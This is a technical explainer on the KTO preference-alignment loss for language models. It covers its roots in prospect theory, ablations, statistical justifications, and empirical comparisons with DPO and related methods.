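KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between uncertain amounts of money. The loss uses two parts of that theory, a reference point and a curve that flattens with distance from that point. It leaves out the theory's account of probability, and its default settings include no loss aversion. The two parts it uses also have statistical justifications, so KTO can work well even if people judge text differently from money.

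### Prospect theory

Classical decision theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, changed both halves of this calculation. In their theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than their total wealth. Each further dollar matters less as the distance from that point grows, which is diminishing sensitivity. A loss also weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is loss aversion. If an outcome lies a distance $d$ from the reference point, its value as a gain or as a loss is

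$$v_{\text{gain}} = d^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, d^{\alpha}$$

The theory replaces probabilities with decision weights because people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones. The median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 10% chance of $50, worth $5 on average, at $9, and a 90% chance of $50, worth $45 on average, at $37.

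The 25 participants, all graduate students, chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median exponent $\alpha$ was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25. With these medians, a gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129. Doubling a gain raises its value by 84%, so the curve bends only slightly. Loss aversion was also visible without curve fitting, since the median participant wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

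### What KTO keeps and changes

In KTO the outcome is a response's log-ratio instead of a sum of money. KTO keeps the reference point, and its logistic curve has the same general shape as prospect theory's original curve, concave above the reference point and convex below it, but bends much more sharply. At a beta of 0.1, moving a good response from 20 above the reference point to 40 above raises its value, measured from the middle of the curve, by about 27%. The same move on the original curve would raise it by 84%. The logistic curve also has a ceiling, which the original lacks.

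Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting on the grounds that people never see the full distribution of a model's possible responses. They also replace Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion weight $\lambda$, which applies only below the reference point, with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for good responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones. Both are 1 by default, which makes the curve symmetrical, so a shift of 10 below the reference point lowers the value by exactly as much as a shift of 10 above raises it. Unequal weights would still differ from loss aversion in the original sense, because $\lambda_D$ applies to every good response, even one that is currently below the reference point. The two approaches coincide if training ends with every good response above the reference point and every bad one below it.

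The recommended ratio of total weight on good examples to total weight on bad ones is between 1 and 1.5, which usually favours gains, whereas a $\lambda$ of 2.25 would correspond to a ratio of about 0.44. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved $\lambda_D$ on a balanced dataset, so that bad examples counted twice as much as good ones, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 30.5% on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Weighting close to human loss aversion therefore made the model worse. Doubling $\lambda_D$, which strongly favoured gains, also lowered accuracy, to 43.0% on GSM8K and 45.3% on BBH.

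A defender of the psychology could reply that rating a response is more like reporting a feeling than accepting a bet. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), human loss aversion is robust in choices, where a recent meta-analysis puts $\lambda$ at 1.96. In reported feelings it is weaker, depends on how researchers ask, and can reverse for small amounts. When language models made the choices, $\lambda$ was about 0.88 to 1.59, which is relevant to datasets such as UltraFeedback, where models supply the ratings. Equal weights may therefore suit the raters better than 2.25, although this defence gives up much of the monetary theory.

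### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also use prospect theory to explain why older methods work. They define a family of human-aware losses, which contains every loss that one can write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x, y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the response. The distribution $Q$ supplies the responses that set the reference point. The function $v_{x,y}$ can be any non-decreasing function, $a_{x,y}$ is a nonzero coefficient, and $C$ is a constant for the dataset. Apart from $r_\theta$, only $Q$ may depend on the policy or the reference model.

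DPO fits the definition if $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $v$ is $\log\sigma$, $a$ is −1, and $Q$ puts all its probability on the rejected response. PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, is harder to fit. It divides each token's probability by its probability under the previous version of the policy, and stops rewarding a change once this ratio passes a set limit. The function $v$ is then the ratio, cut off at the limit, and $a$ is minus the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than expected. The proof needs a reference point of zero, which it gets by mixing the current and previous policies in the proportions that make the average log-ratio zero. This is mathematically valid, but the mixture is hard to interpret as a description of anyone's expectations.

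The definition requires neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion, since $v$ may be a straight line. It does exclude losses that contain a next-token training term. When the policy and the reference model are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss has the same value whichever model is used for both, whereas a next-token term still varies with the model.

To see whether membership matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses with two others. The human-aware ones were DPO and an offline version of PPO, which learned from a fixed dataset with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. The others were:

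- conditional supervised fine-tuning, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each response during training and asks for "good" afterwards
- SLiC, which trains the model to put the chosen response ahead of the rejected one by a margin and adds a next-token term.

The experiments used four Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the responses that fine-tuning would have used as targets. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the others at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two largest, the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. Only those two reached a win rate of 50%, and only with human-aware losses. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods added much to supervised fine-tuning.

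Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. Its rewards only indicated which response was chosen, so this result suggested that simple good and bad labels might be enough, and it led to KTO. The comparison is weaker evidence about the psychological theory. Only the two human-aware methods measured change from a reference model in these experiments, and that alone could explain the gap between them and the other two methods.

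### Which parts of the curve matter

A more direct test is to change KTO one part at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this when training a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
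| Concave curve, $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The concave version uses DPO's curve, so examples that strongly contradict their labels keep almost their full weight. Its scores are close to DPO's 40.0 and 44.1, which suggests that most of KTO's advantage on these two tests comes from flattening the curve for such examples.

If KTO's value function is a straight line, every example keeps the same weight however far the policy has moved. The loss also has no lower limit, because the policy can always make a bad response less likely. Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted version of DPO had the same defect and produced summaries of one repeated word. The damage to KTO was less widespread. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat answers with those of a baseline model, the straight-line version won 10.3% of comparisons, against 12.5% for standard KTO and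 6.4% for the model before training.

Prospect theory includes a reference point and an S-shaped curve, so the results are compatible with it. But the human curve, with its exponent of 0.88, is much closer to the straight line that failed on BBH than to the logistic curve that succeeded. The strong flattening and upper limit that helped do not come from the data on gambles. The evidence is also thin, with only one score per version, from one starting model and one dataset, and the versions rank differently on different benchmarks. On TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, the concave version scored 36.6 and standard KTO 31.2.

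### Explanations without psychology

Statistics offers its own reason for a bounded S-shaped curve. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which $\ell(t) + \ell(-t)$ is constant. KTO has this property when its weights are equal: if a response's loss is 0.3 when its label is "good", it would be 0.7 if the label were "bad". Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, and let $L$ be the loss with correct labels. The expected loss is then

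$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,(1 - L) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,L$$

With 20% of labels wrong, this is $0.2 + 0.6L$. As long as fewer than half are wrong, the policy with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct labels. DPO's loss, which has no upper limit, lacks this property.

Nishimori and colleagues prove their result for pairs. It holds even if errors in one direction are more common, because swapping the two responses in a pair also swaps the label. Single responses can't be swapped this way, so uneven errors change the balance between good and bad examples. If raters wrongly reject 30% of good responses and wrongly approve 10% of bad ones, then by the same algebra the errors multiply the weight of good examples by 0.4 and that of bad ones by 0.8. This has the same effect as an unintended loss aversion of 2, and a higher $\lambda_D$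 would correct for it.

The reference point has a statistical justification as well. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from DPO and treat the implicit reward as the score of an ordinary classifier that separates good responses from bad. They subtract a baseline $\delta$ from each score. For a pair with implicit rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, the classifier's loss is always larger than DPO's:

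$$-\log\sigma(r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - r_l) \;>\; -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

To see why, write $a = r_w - \delta$ and $b = \delta - r_l$. The left side is the logarithm of $(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{-b})$, which expands to $1 + e^{-(a+b)}$ plus two positive terms. The right side is the logarithm of $1 + e^{-(a+b)}$, since $\delta$ cancels in the sum $a + b$. Training the classifier therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, and it needs only single labels. The bound is lowest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. In practice, Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad examples.

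In the earlier worked example, the implicit rewards were 0.2 and −0.1 and the DPO loss was 0.554. The best baseline, 0.05, gives a classifier loss of 1.242. If the log-ratios fall to −4 and −7, the DPO loss stays the same, but a baseline of 0 would give a classifier loss of 1.316. Moving the baseline to −0.55 brings it back to 1.242. The classifier loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but it is still more than twice as large, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that lowering an upper bound need not minimise the quantity it bounds.

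Their method did better than KTO in their own tests. They trained two models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, and scored them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a model judges responses to chat prompts.

| Starting model | Test | KTO | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 27.8 | 31.4 |
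| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 47.8 | 50.6 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points, so those gaps are weak evidence at best. Every method used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of what KTO's inventors recommend, which may have hurt KTO's performance.

Jung and colleagues also tracked KTO's reference point while training Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of preference pairs. The reference point fell to zero early on, which left KTO as a bounded loss with no baseline. They had already fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate to fall to zero in that case.

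The binary classifier uses $\log\sigma$, the same concave curve that lowered KTO's scores in the test on Mistral 7B. The two groups' results therefore conflict on whether it helps to flatten the curve for examples that contradict their labels. Differences in baselines, learning rates or the number of wrong labels in the data may explain this.

### Can equal preferences hide different values?

Ethayarajh and colleagues give a theoretical argument for modelling value directly in their Theorem 4.2. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the best policy, but it can change how much a person values the responses. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0. With a beta of 1 and a reference point of 0, their values on the logistic curve are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.95, but the first response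 still wins 73% of comparisons. So a person who likes one response and is lukewarm about the other can have the same preferences as someone who is delighted with both.

The revised version of the paper states that this result holds only if the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. That could be true of a rater with an absolute standard, but KTO's reference point moves with the rewards. In KTO's derivation, it corresponds to the average reward of the policy's responses, so adding 3 to every reward adds 3 to the average. If the policy gives the two responses equal probability, the average rises from 0.5 to 3.5, and the values stay at 0.62 and 0.38.

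The shift does not change the log-ratios from which KTO calculates value. The best policy's log-ratio is $r(x, y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, and adding 3 to the rewards raises both terms by $3/\beta$, so the increases cancel. Ratings of single responses can show that a person likes both responses, which a comparison cannot. But the policy cannot represent this by raising the log-ratios of all responses to the prompt, because its probabilities must sum to one.

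Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. The theorem alone does not explain how this would happen, because a shift that applies equally to every response to a prompt leaves both methods' log-ratios unchanged.

### Putting probability weighting back

Two of KTO's inventors later returned to the part of the theory that KTO had left out. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) ask why online training, in which the policy generates new responses as it learns, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset. They propose that people have a distorted impression of what a model is likely to produce, and that the policy's own responses match this impression better than responses from other models.

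Liu and colleagues then connect the distortion to clipping, the limit that PPO places on probability ratios. GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, also uses clipping. They imitate human probability weighting by ignoring a token when its probability ratio falls below a random threshold. Clipping is the special case in which the threshold is not random.

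This link is weaker than it sounds. The threshold follows a Beta distribution whose first parameter sets the curvature of the human weighting function. For people, that parameter lies between 0 and 1, and Tversky and Kahneman's median for gains was 0.61. The distribution concentrates on a single value between its extremes only if the parameter grows without limit, so clipping is a limiting case of the general sampling rule, far outside the range that describes people.

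The practical method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. It regularly replaces the reference model with the policy from the previous step, and it clips each token's probability ratio before computing the loss, to between 0.22 and 4.48 in the main experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after ordinary online training as after offline training. With both changes, offline training did as well as online training, provided that the responses were not too improbable under the initial reference model.

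Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without the updates, results were as poor as those of ordinary offline training. Clipping was necessary to close the rest of the gap. Liu and colleagues justify the updates by saying that people's standards rise as the model improves, but PPO already updates its comparison model to keep training steps small. The method also worked on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where a small Qwen model scored 59.3% on the MATH500 test whether it used new samples every 64 steps or at every step. Whether those answers are correct does not depend on how people perceive probability, so a purely technical explanation fits this result at least as well. Liu and colleagues reply that the reasoning is still in human language.

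Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes, and consider this distortion intractable to measure over so many possible outputs. They also write that the value curve for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text, and they leave open which curve and reference point would be right. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different reference point for reasoning tasks. It argues that raters compare what they see with the best outcome that could have followed, and so may prefer an unfinished solution that looks likely to turn out well. KTO's baseline is the average response, which would be too low a standard for such raters.

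## When does KTO do better than DPO?

KTO can learn from single ratings, which DPO cannot use, so the two can be compared directly only on paired data. KTO's inventors reported in 2024 that it equalled or beat DPO even on paired data. Later independent studies have mostly found small differences, some favouring KTO and others DPO. The case for KTO is stronger when good and bad ratings are unequal in number or when developers skip supervised fine-tuning, although most of the evidence in both situations comes from KTO's inventors.

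### The inventors' experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared the two methods on the Pythia and Llama models from their study of human-aware losses, which range from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained on three public preference datasets, splitting each pair into separate examples for KTO, and again had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the fine-tuning targets. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues infer that the gap appears only above a minimum model capacity. However, size alone cannot explain the results, because the difference was significant for the 7-billion-parameter Llama but not for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

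Without fine-tuning, models trained with DPO wrote much longer responses and tended to invent entire conversations, which explains part of the gap between DPO and KTO. KTO left response length roughly unchanged. On the two largest Llama models, KTO was the only method in the study that did about as well without fine-tuning as with it.

KTO's inventors got less uniform results on newer models. For Llama-3 8B, skipping fine-tuning before KTO lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 60.2% to 57.9% and left BBH at about 65%. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored 20.4% on BBH with KTO alone and 32.4% with fine-tuning first. The two Qwen runs also used different values of beta, which may account for some of that difference.

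KTO's largest lead over DPO came in the experiment with Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback. Besides the tests already described, the table includes MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The last column shows results for KTO trained on only one response from each pair.

| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
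| GSM8K | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO averages 39.9 over the six tests, against 36.1 for DPO, and GSM8K accounts for more than half of the difference. On TydiQA, KTO scored 5.3 points below DPO, but KTO with half the data scored 1.2 points above it. The two KTO runs differ by 6.5 points, which suggests that confirming gaps of this size takes more than one run per method.

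The last column also suggests that KTO's lead doesn't come only from extra training updates. When KTO trains on both responses in each pair, it makes twice as many updates per epoch as DPO, because a batch of 32 holds 32 pairs for DPO but 32 single responses for KTO. With one response per prompt, both methods make the same number of updates, and KTO still led by 10 points on GSM8K.

To test KTO on unequal numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the complete dataset. This is good evidence that KTO tolerates imbalance, but weaker evidence that it beats DPO, because DPO had barely improved on supervised fine-tuning alone in models of this size.

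*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* repeats the test of training on one response per prompt with OpenAssistant, where the responses to a prompt do not depend on each other. GPT-4 preferred Mistral-7B's answers to the reference answers 60.0% of the time after DPO, 65.2% after KTO on all the responses, and 63.1% after KTO on one response per prompt. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so neither lead over DPO is statistically significant.

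Human judges found a wider gap. Workers at an annotation company chose between the model's reply and the reference answer for 256 conversations from the OpenAssistant test set. They skipped questions that required specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%, a difference of 23 comparisons that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on only 68.7% of KTO's comparisons and 65.9% of DPO's, which is a reason to give their verdict some weight. However, the test covers only one trained model per method, so its margin of error accounts for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs.

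If anything, DPO's default learning rate, which these comparisons used for both methods, worked against KTO.

### Raters who contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect KTO to handle disagreement among raters better than DPO. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and more than half of the raters prefer A. In Theorem 4.3, they state that the best policy under DPO can still give B the higher probability. A KTO update, by contrast, always makes A more likely relative to B if $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$.

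The result for DPO follows from its loss on such a prompt. If $u$ is the scaled margin of A over B, the loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

It reaches its minimum when $\sigma(u) = p$, that is, when the policy's predicted preference matches the actual share of raters. Solving for the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

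If 60% of raters prefer A and beta is 0.1, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. B therefore stays more likely than A if the reference model made it more than about 58 times as likely. For example, if the reference model gives B a probability of 99% and A 1%, the best DPO policy raises A only to 37%. The table shows how large the ratio of B's probability to A's must be in the reference model for B to stay more likely.

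| Raters who prefer A | Beta of 0.1 | Beta of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 58 times | 2.3 times |
| 75% | 59,000 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 3.5 billion times | 81 times |

KTO splits each comparison, so with the same raters A is marked good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time, and B the reverse. With both weights at 1, and with $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the policy's estimates that each response is good, the combined loss is

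$$0.6(1 - s_A) + 0.4\,s_A + 0.4(1 - s_B) + 0.6\,s_B = 1 - 0.2\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Raising $s_A$ or lowering $s_B$ always reduces this loss, whichever response the reference model favoured.

The theorem compares the end point of DPO with the direction of a single KTO step, so the comparison is not like for like. DPO's first step also makes A more likely relative to B, but DPO stops once the margin reflects the 60% majority. KTO's loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely, so with unlimited training the policy would approach answering A every time. It would do so even for a majority of 51%, for which DPO would multiply the odds of A by only about 1.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that it could make people's preferences more alike if such models were widely used.

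DPO fits the raters' preference correctly even when B remains more probable than A. Its implicit reward ranks A above B by exactly the margin that a 60% majority implies under the Bradley-Terry model. B stays ahead because of the KL penalty, which DPO shares with RLHF. A developer who finds this penalty too strong can lower beta. With beta at 0.05, the factor for a 60% majority is about 3,300, and A's probability in the example rises to 97%.

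Long responses easily meet the theorem's condition, which counts in its favour. A factor of 58 in probability is a difference of about 4 in log-probability. Two 400-token responses differ by that much if their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.01. But a real model can write countless other responses, and what its answers are like in general matters more than which of two exact wordings is more likely.

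Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from the theorem that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when preferences are intransitive (when they form cycles). But the theorem covers only disagreement about two responses, and a cycle needs at least three.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" gives more cautious advice than the theorem might suggest. It recommends KTO when feedback consists of good and bad labels, especially in unequal numbers. According to the paper, DPO should work better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may fail to learn the difficult examples. The paper attributes KTO's good results on public datasets to contradictions between the many people who supplied the ratings, and suggests that even feedback from models, as in UltraFeedback, is noisy enough to favour KTO. This is plausible, but none of the paper's experiments varied the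 share of wrong or contradictory labels.

### Independent comparisons

*Insights into Alignment* (2024), an early independent study, compared KTO with DPO and two other preference methods on Mistral, with and without supervised fine-tuning. KTO had the best results on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and on every academic benchmark except MMLU, where DPO was ahead by less than a point. KTO's result on GSM8K was especially strong.

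Other early results were less favourable to KTO. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, which uses preference pairs but drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. SimPO beat KTO on AlpacaEval 2 in each of four training set-ups, scoring between 21.5 and 44.7 against KTO's 13.1 to 33.1. It also led by 3 to 11 points on Arena-Hard in all four, but the two were nearly level on MT-Bench. These results show that KTO's lead over DPO in 2024 did not make it the best method available, though they come from SimPO's inventors and do not show how KTO compares with DPO.

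Three studies from 2026 allow a more direct comparison. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on pairs the models generated from GSM8K's training problems. Every method ran in the same software with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and KTO and DPO both had a beta of 0.1. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used synthetic preferences to update a model's factual knowledge and tested the model on QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark. It used the same data, learning rate and random seed for both methods.

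The third comparison uses a search agent, a model that looks for information on the web over many steps. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried both KTO and DPO after supervised fine-tuning. They tested the results on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and used a language model to judge the answers.

| Study and model | Test | KTO | DPO |
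|---|---|---|---|
| *Insights into Alignment*, Mistral | MMLU | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| *Insights into Alignment*, Mistral after fine-tuning | MMLU | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Li, 0.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Li, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Li, 3 billion | GSM8K | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| Li, 7 billion | GSM8K | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| *Style-Debiased DPO*, end of training | QuALITY | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, 9 billion | BrowseComp | 57.0 | 49.5 |
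| Chen and colleagues, 27 billion | BrowseComp | 66.5 | 63.5 |

Most of these gaps are too small to show which method is better. Li also trained DPO and 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five random seeds each. KTO averaged 50.5% on GSM8K and DPO 49.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.62$). None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Li concludes that practitioners can safely use DPO. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a model of the same size scored 26.6% with KTO and 26.5% with DPO.

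KTO's clearest loss in the table is Li's result at 7 billion parameters, where it lost by 3.6 points. This fits the inventors' prediction, since school mathematics problems have definite answers and probably yield cleaner labels than opinions about chat responses. But the comparison rests on very few training runs. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed were 4 points apart. An error in Li's software also made earlier runs with different seeds identical, and after correcting it, Li repeated the experiments only for smaller models.

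Part of KTO's deficit may come from answer format rather than mathematical ability. Li's main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form, and the untrained model of 3 billion parameters scored 10.7% by that rule but 62.9% under a more lenient one. Of the four preference methods at 7 billion parameters, KTO was the worst at producing the expected form. Format may also have contributed to KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K in the inventors' experiment, which also used exact matching.

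KTO's settings in these studies were not ideal either. Li used a fifth of the learning rate that KTO's inventors recommend, and the other two studies from 2026 used a tenth. Li's configuration also processes prompts one at a time and updates the model after every eight, which may have given KTO a poor estimate of its reference point. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, reports that KTO's rewards and gradients became unstable during training. It attributes the instability to the reference point flattening the loss at the wrong times, and proposes a modified version, KTO-S.

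In a larger benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave every algorithm the same amount of tuning. They tried three values of each of three settings, including learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$. In more than 3,500 runs, they trained a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers. They name DPO, but not KTO, among the five methods that were consistently the best. However, their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, an advantage that ordinary DPO lacks. A larger Gemma model judged the win rates, and they estimate that it was right about 70% of the time.

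### A released model trained with KTO

Bathys is the most favourable case for KTO in the table. Chen and colleagues trained both sizes from Qwen models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, KTO, and reinforcement learning on new searches. They published the weights of both sizes and part of the KTO data in November 2026.

KTO needs only one label for a whole search, which can run to dozens of steps. Chen and colleagues marked a search good if it was complete and the evidence supported its answer. They marked it bad if the answer was wrong or missing, or if the model ran out of time, misused a tool, settled too early on a plausible candidate, or kept searching after finding enough evidence. For DPO, they used the same collection but paired successful searches with typical failures.

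KTO raised accuracy above that of supervised fine-tuning, from 53.5% to 57.0% for the smaller model and from 65.0% to 66.5% for the larger. DPO lowered it to 49.5% and 63.5%. KTO's lead over DPO was 15 questions out of 200 for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Chen and colleagues say these figures do not establish statistical significance. They add that the comparison tests two complete recipes, since the choice of pairs may have hurt DPO as much as its loss function did.

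The models also timed out more often after KTO, even though timing out was one of the reasons a search could be labelled bad. The share of searches that timed out rose from 9.5% to 20.0% in the smaller model and from 15.5% to 26.0% in the larger one. Chen and colleagues link this to the self-checking that KTO had encouraged. Stopping after KTO would have left a developer with a more accurate but less reliable agent. The reinforcement learning stage that followed cut timeouts to 0.5% in the smaller model and 4.5% in the larger one.

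### Feedback that was never paired

Splitting preference pairs into single examples gives KTO an easy test, because every prompt then has both a good and a bad response. User ratings may lack this balance. For example, people may give a thumbs up mostly to answers about cooking and a thumbs down mostly to answers about tax law. A model trained on such ratings can lower its loss partly by treating the two subjects differently, without learning what makes an answer good. The original KTO test that removed 90% of the good examples avoids this problem, because deleting examples at random leaves the mix of subjects about the same.

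Jung and colleagues' binary classifier method includes a correction for this situation, called underlying distribution matching, which makes training proceed as if the good and bad examples came from the same mix of prompts. They report that their method gave the best results on data where the two mixes differed, across two base models and three datasets. KTO's weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ cannot correct for this difference, because they change the total influence of good and bad examples but not the mix of prompts within each group.

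Developers have also adapted KTO to models for which the log-ratio is hard to compute. A diffusion language model starts with every token of the response hidden and reveals the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order, so the probability of the finished response is not a simple product of next-token probabilities. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability with an estimate of a lower bound on it. The estimate comes from hiding random parts of the response and measuring how well the model fills them in. The policy's estimate minus the reference model's then replaces the log-ratio.

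Jindal and colleagues also changed the reference point. They subtract the average score of the responses in the batch, because evaluating mismatched pairs would require more of these computationally demanding estimates. The average uses matched responses, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had deliberately avoided. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, subtracting the batch average raised win rates by 5 to 9 percentage points over using no baseline, but they did not compare it with using mismatched pairs.

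Jindal and colleagues applied KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the model trained on about 13,500 single ratings beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons, and the one trained on UltraFeedback did so in 62.3%. LLaDA-1.5, which LLaDA's developers had trained from the same model on about 350,000 pairs with a method similar to DPO, won 57.2% and 60.3% on the same two sets of test prompts. Jindal and colleagues caution that the comparison is not like-for-like, because their models were trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts and LLaDA-1.5 was not. The results therefore show that single ratings can improve a diffusion model, but not that they work better than pairs. The model trained on UltraFeedback also scored 82.8% on GSM8K, up from the original's 79.5%, and changed by less than a point on four other benchmarks.

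A repeat of the unequal-ratings test removed either good or bad examples and adjusted the weights so that both groups kept the same total influence. Removing good examples lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget for ratings would do better to collect more good responses than to rely on a higher $\lambda_D$ to make up for their absence.

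## What does direct reward optimisation add to KTO?

KTO turns every rating into a good or bad label and compares responses with a baseline shared across a group of prompts. Direct reward optimisation, which Richemond and colleagues introduced a few months later, uses numerical scores and learns a separate baseline for each prompt. The baseline comes from a second network, the value function, which is trained alongside the policy.

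### The squared loss

The derivation starts from the formula behind DPO, in which a reward is a scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Richemond and colleagues write tau for the coefficient that DPO calls beta, and $V^*(x)$ for the prompt's term, $\tau \log Z(x)$. For the best policy, the formula becomes

$$r(x, y) - V^*(x) = \tau\, h^*(x, y), \qquad V^*(x) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

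With only one response, $V^*(x)$ does not cancel as it does in DPO. Direct reward optimisation therefore trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a value function $V_\varphi$ to make the two sides of the equation agree on the collected responses, and it penalises the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \varphi) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y, r)}\Big[\big(r - V_\varphi(x) - \tau\, h_\theta(x, y)\big)^2\Big]$$

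The quantity inside the square is the residual. A gradient descent step makes a response more likely if its residual is positive and less likely if it is negative, weighting the update in proportion to the residual's size.

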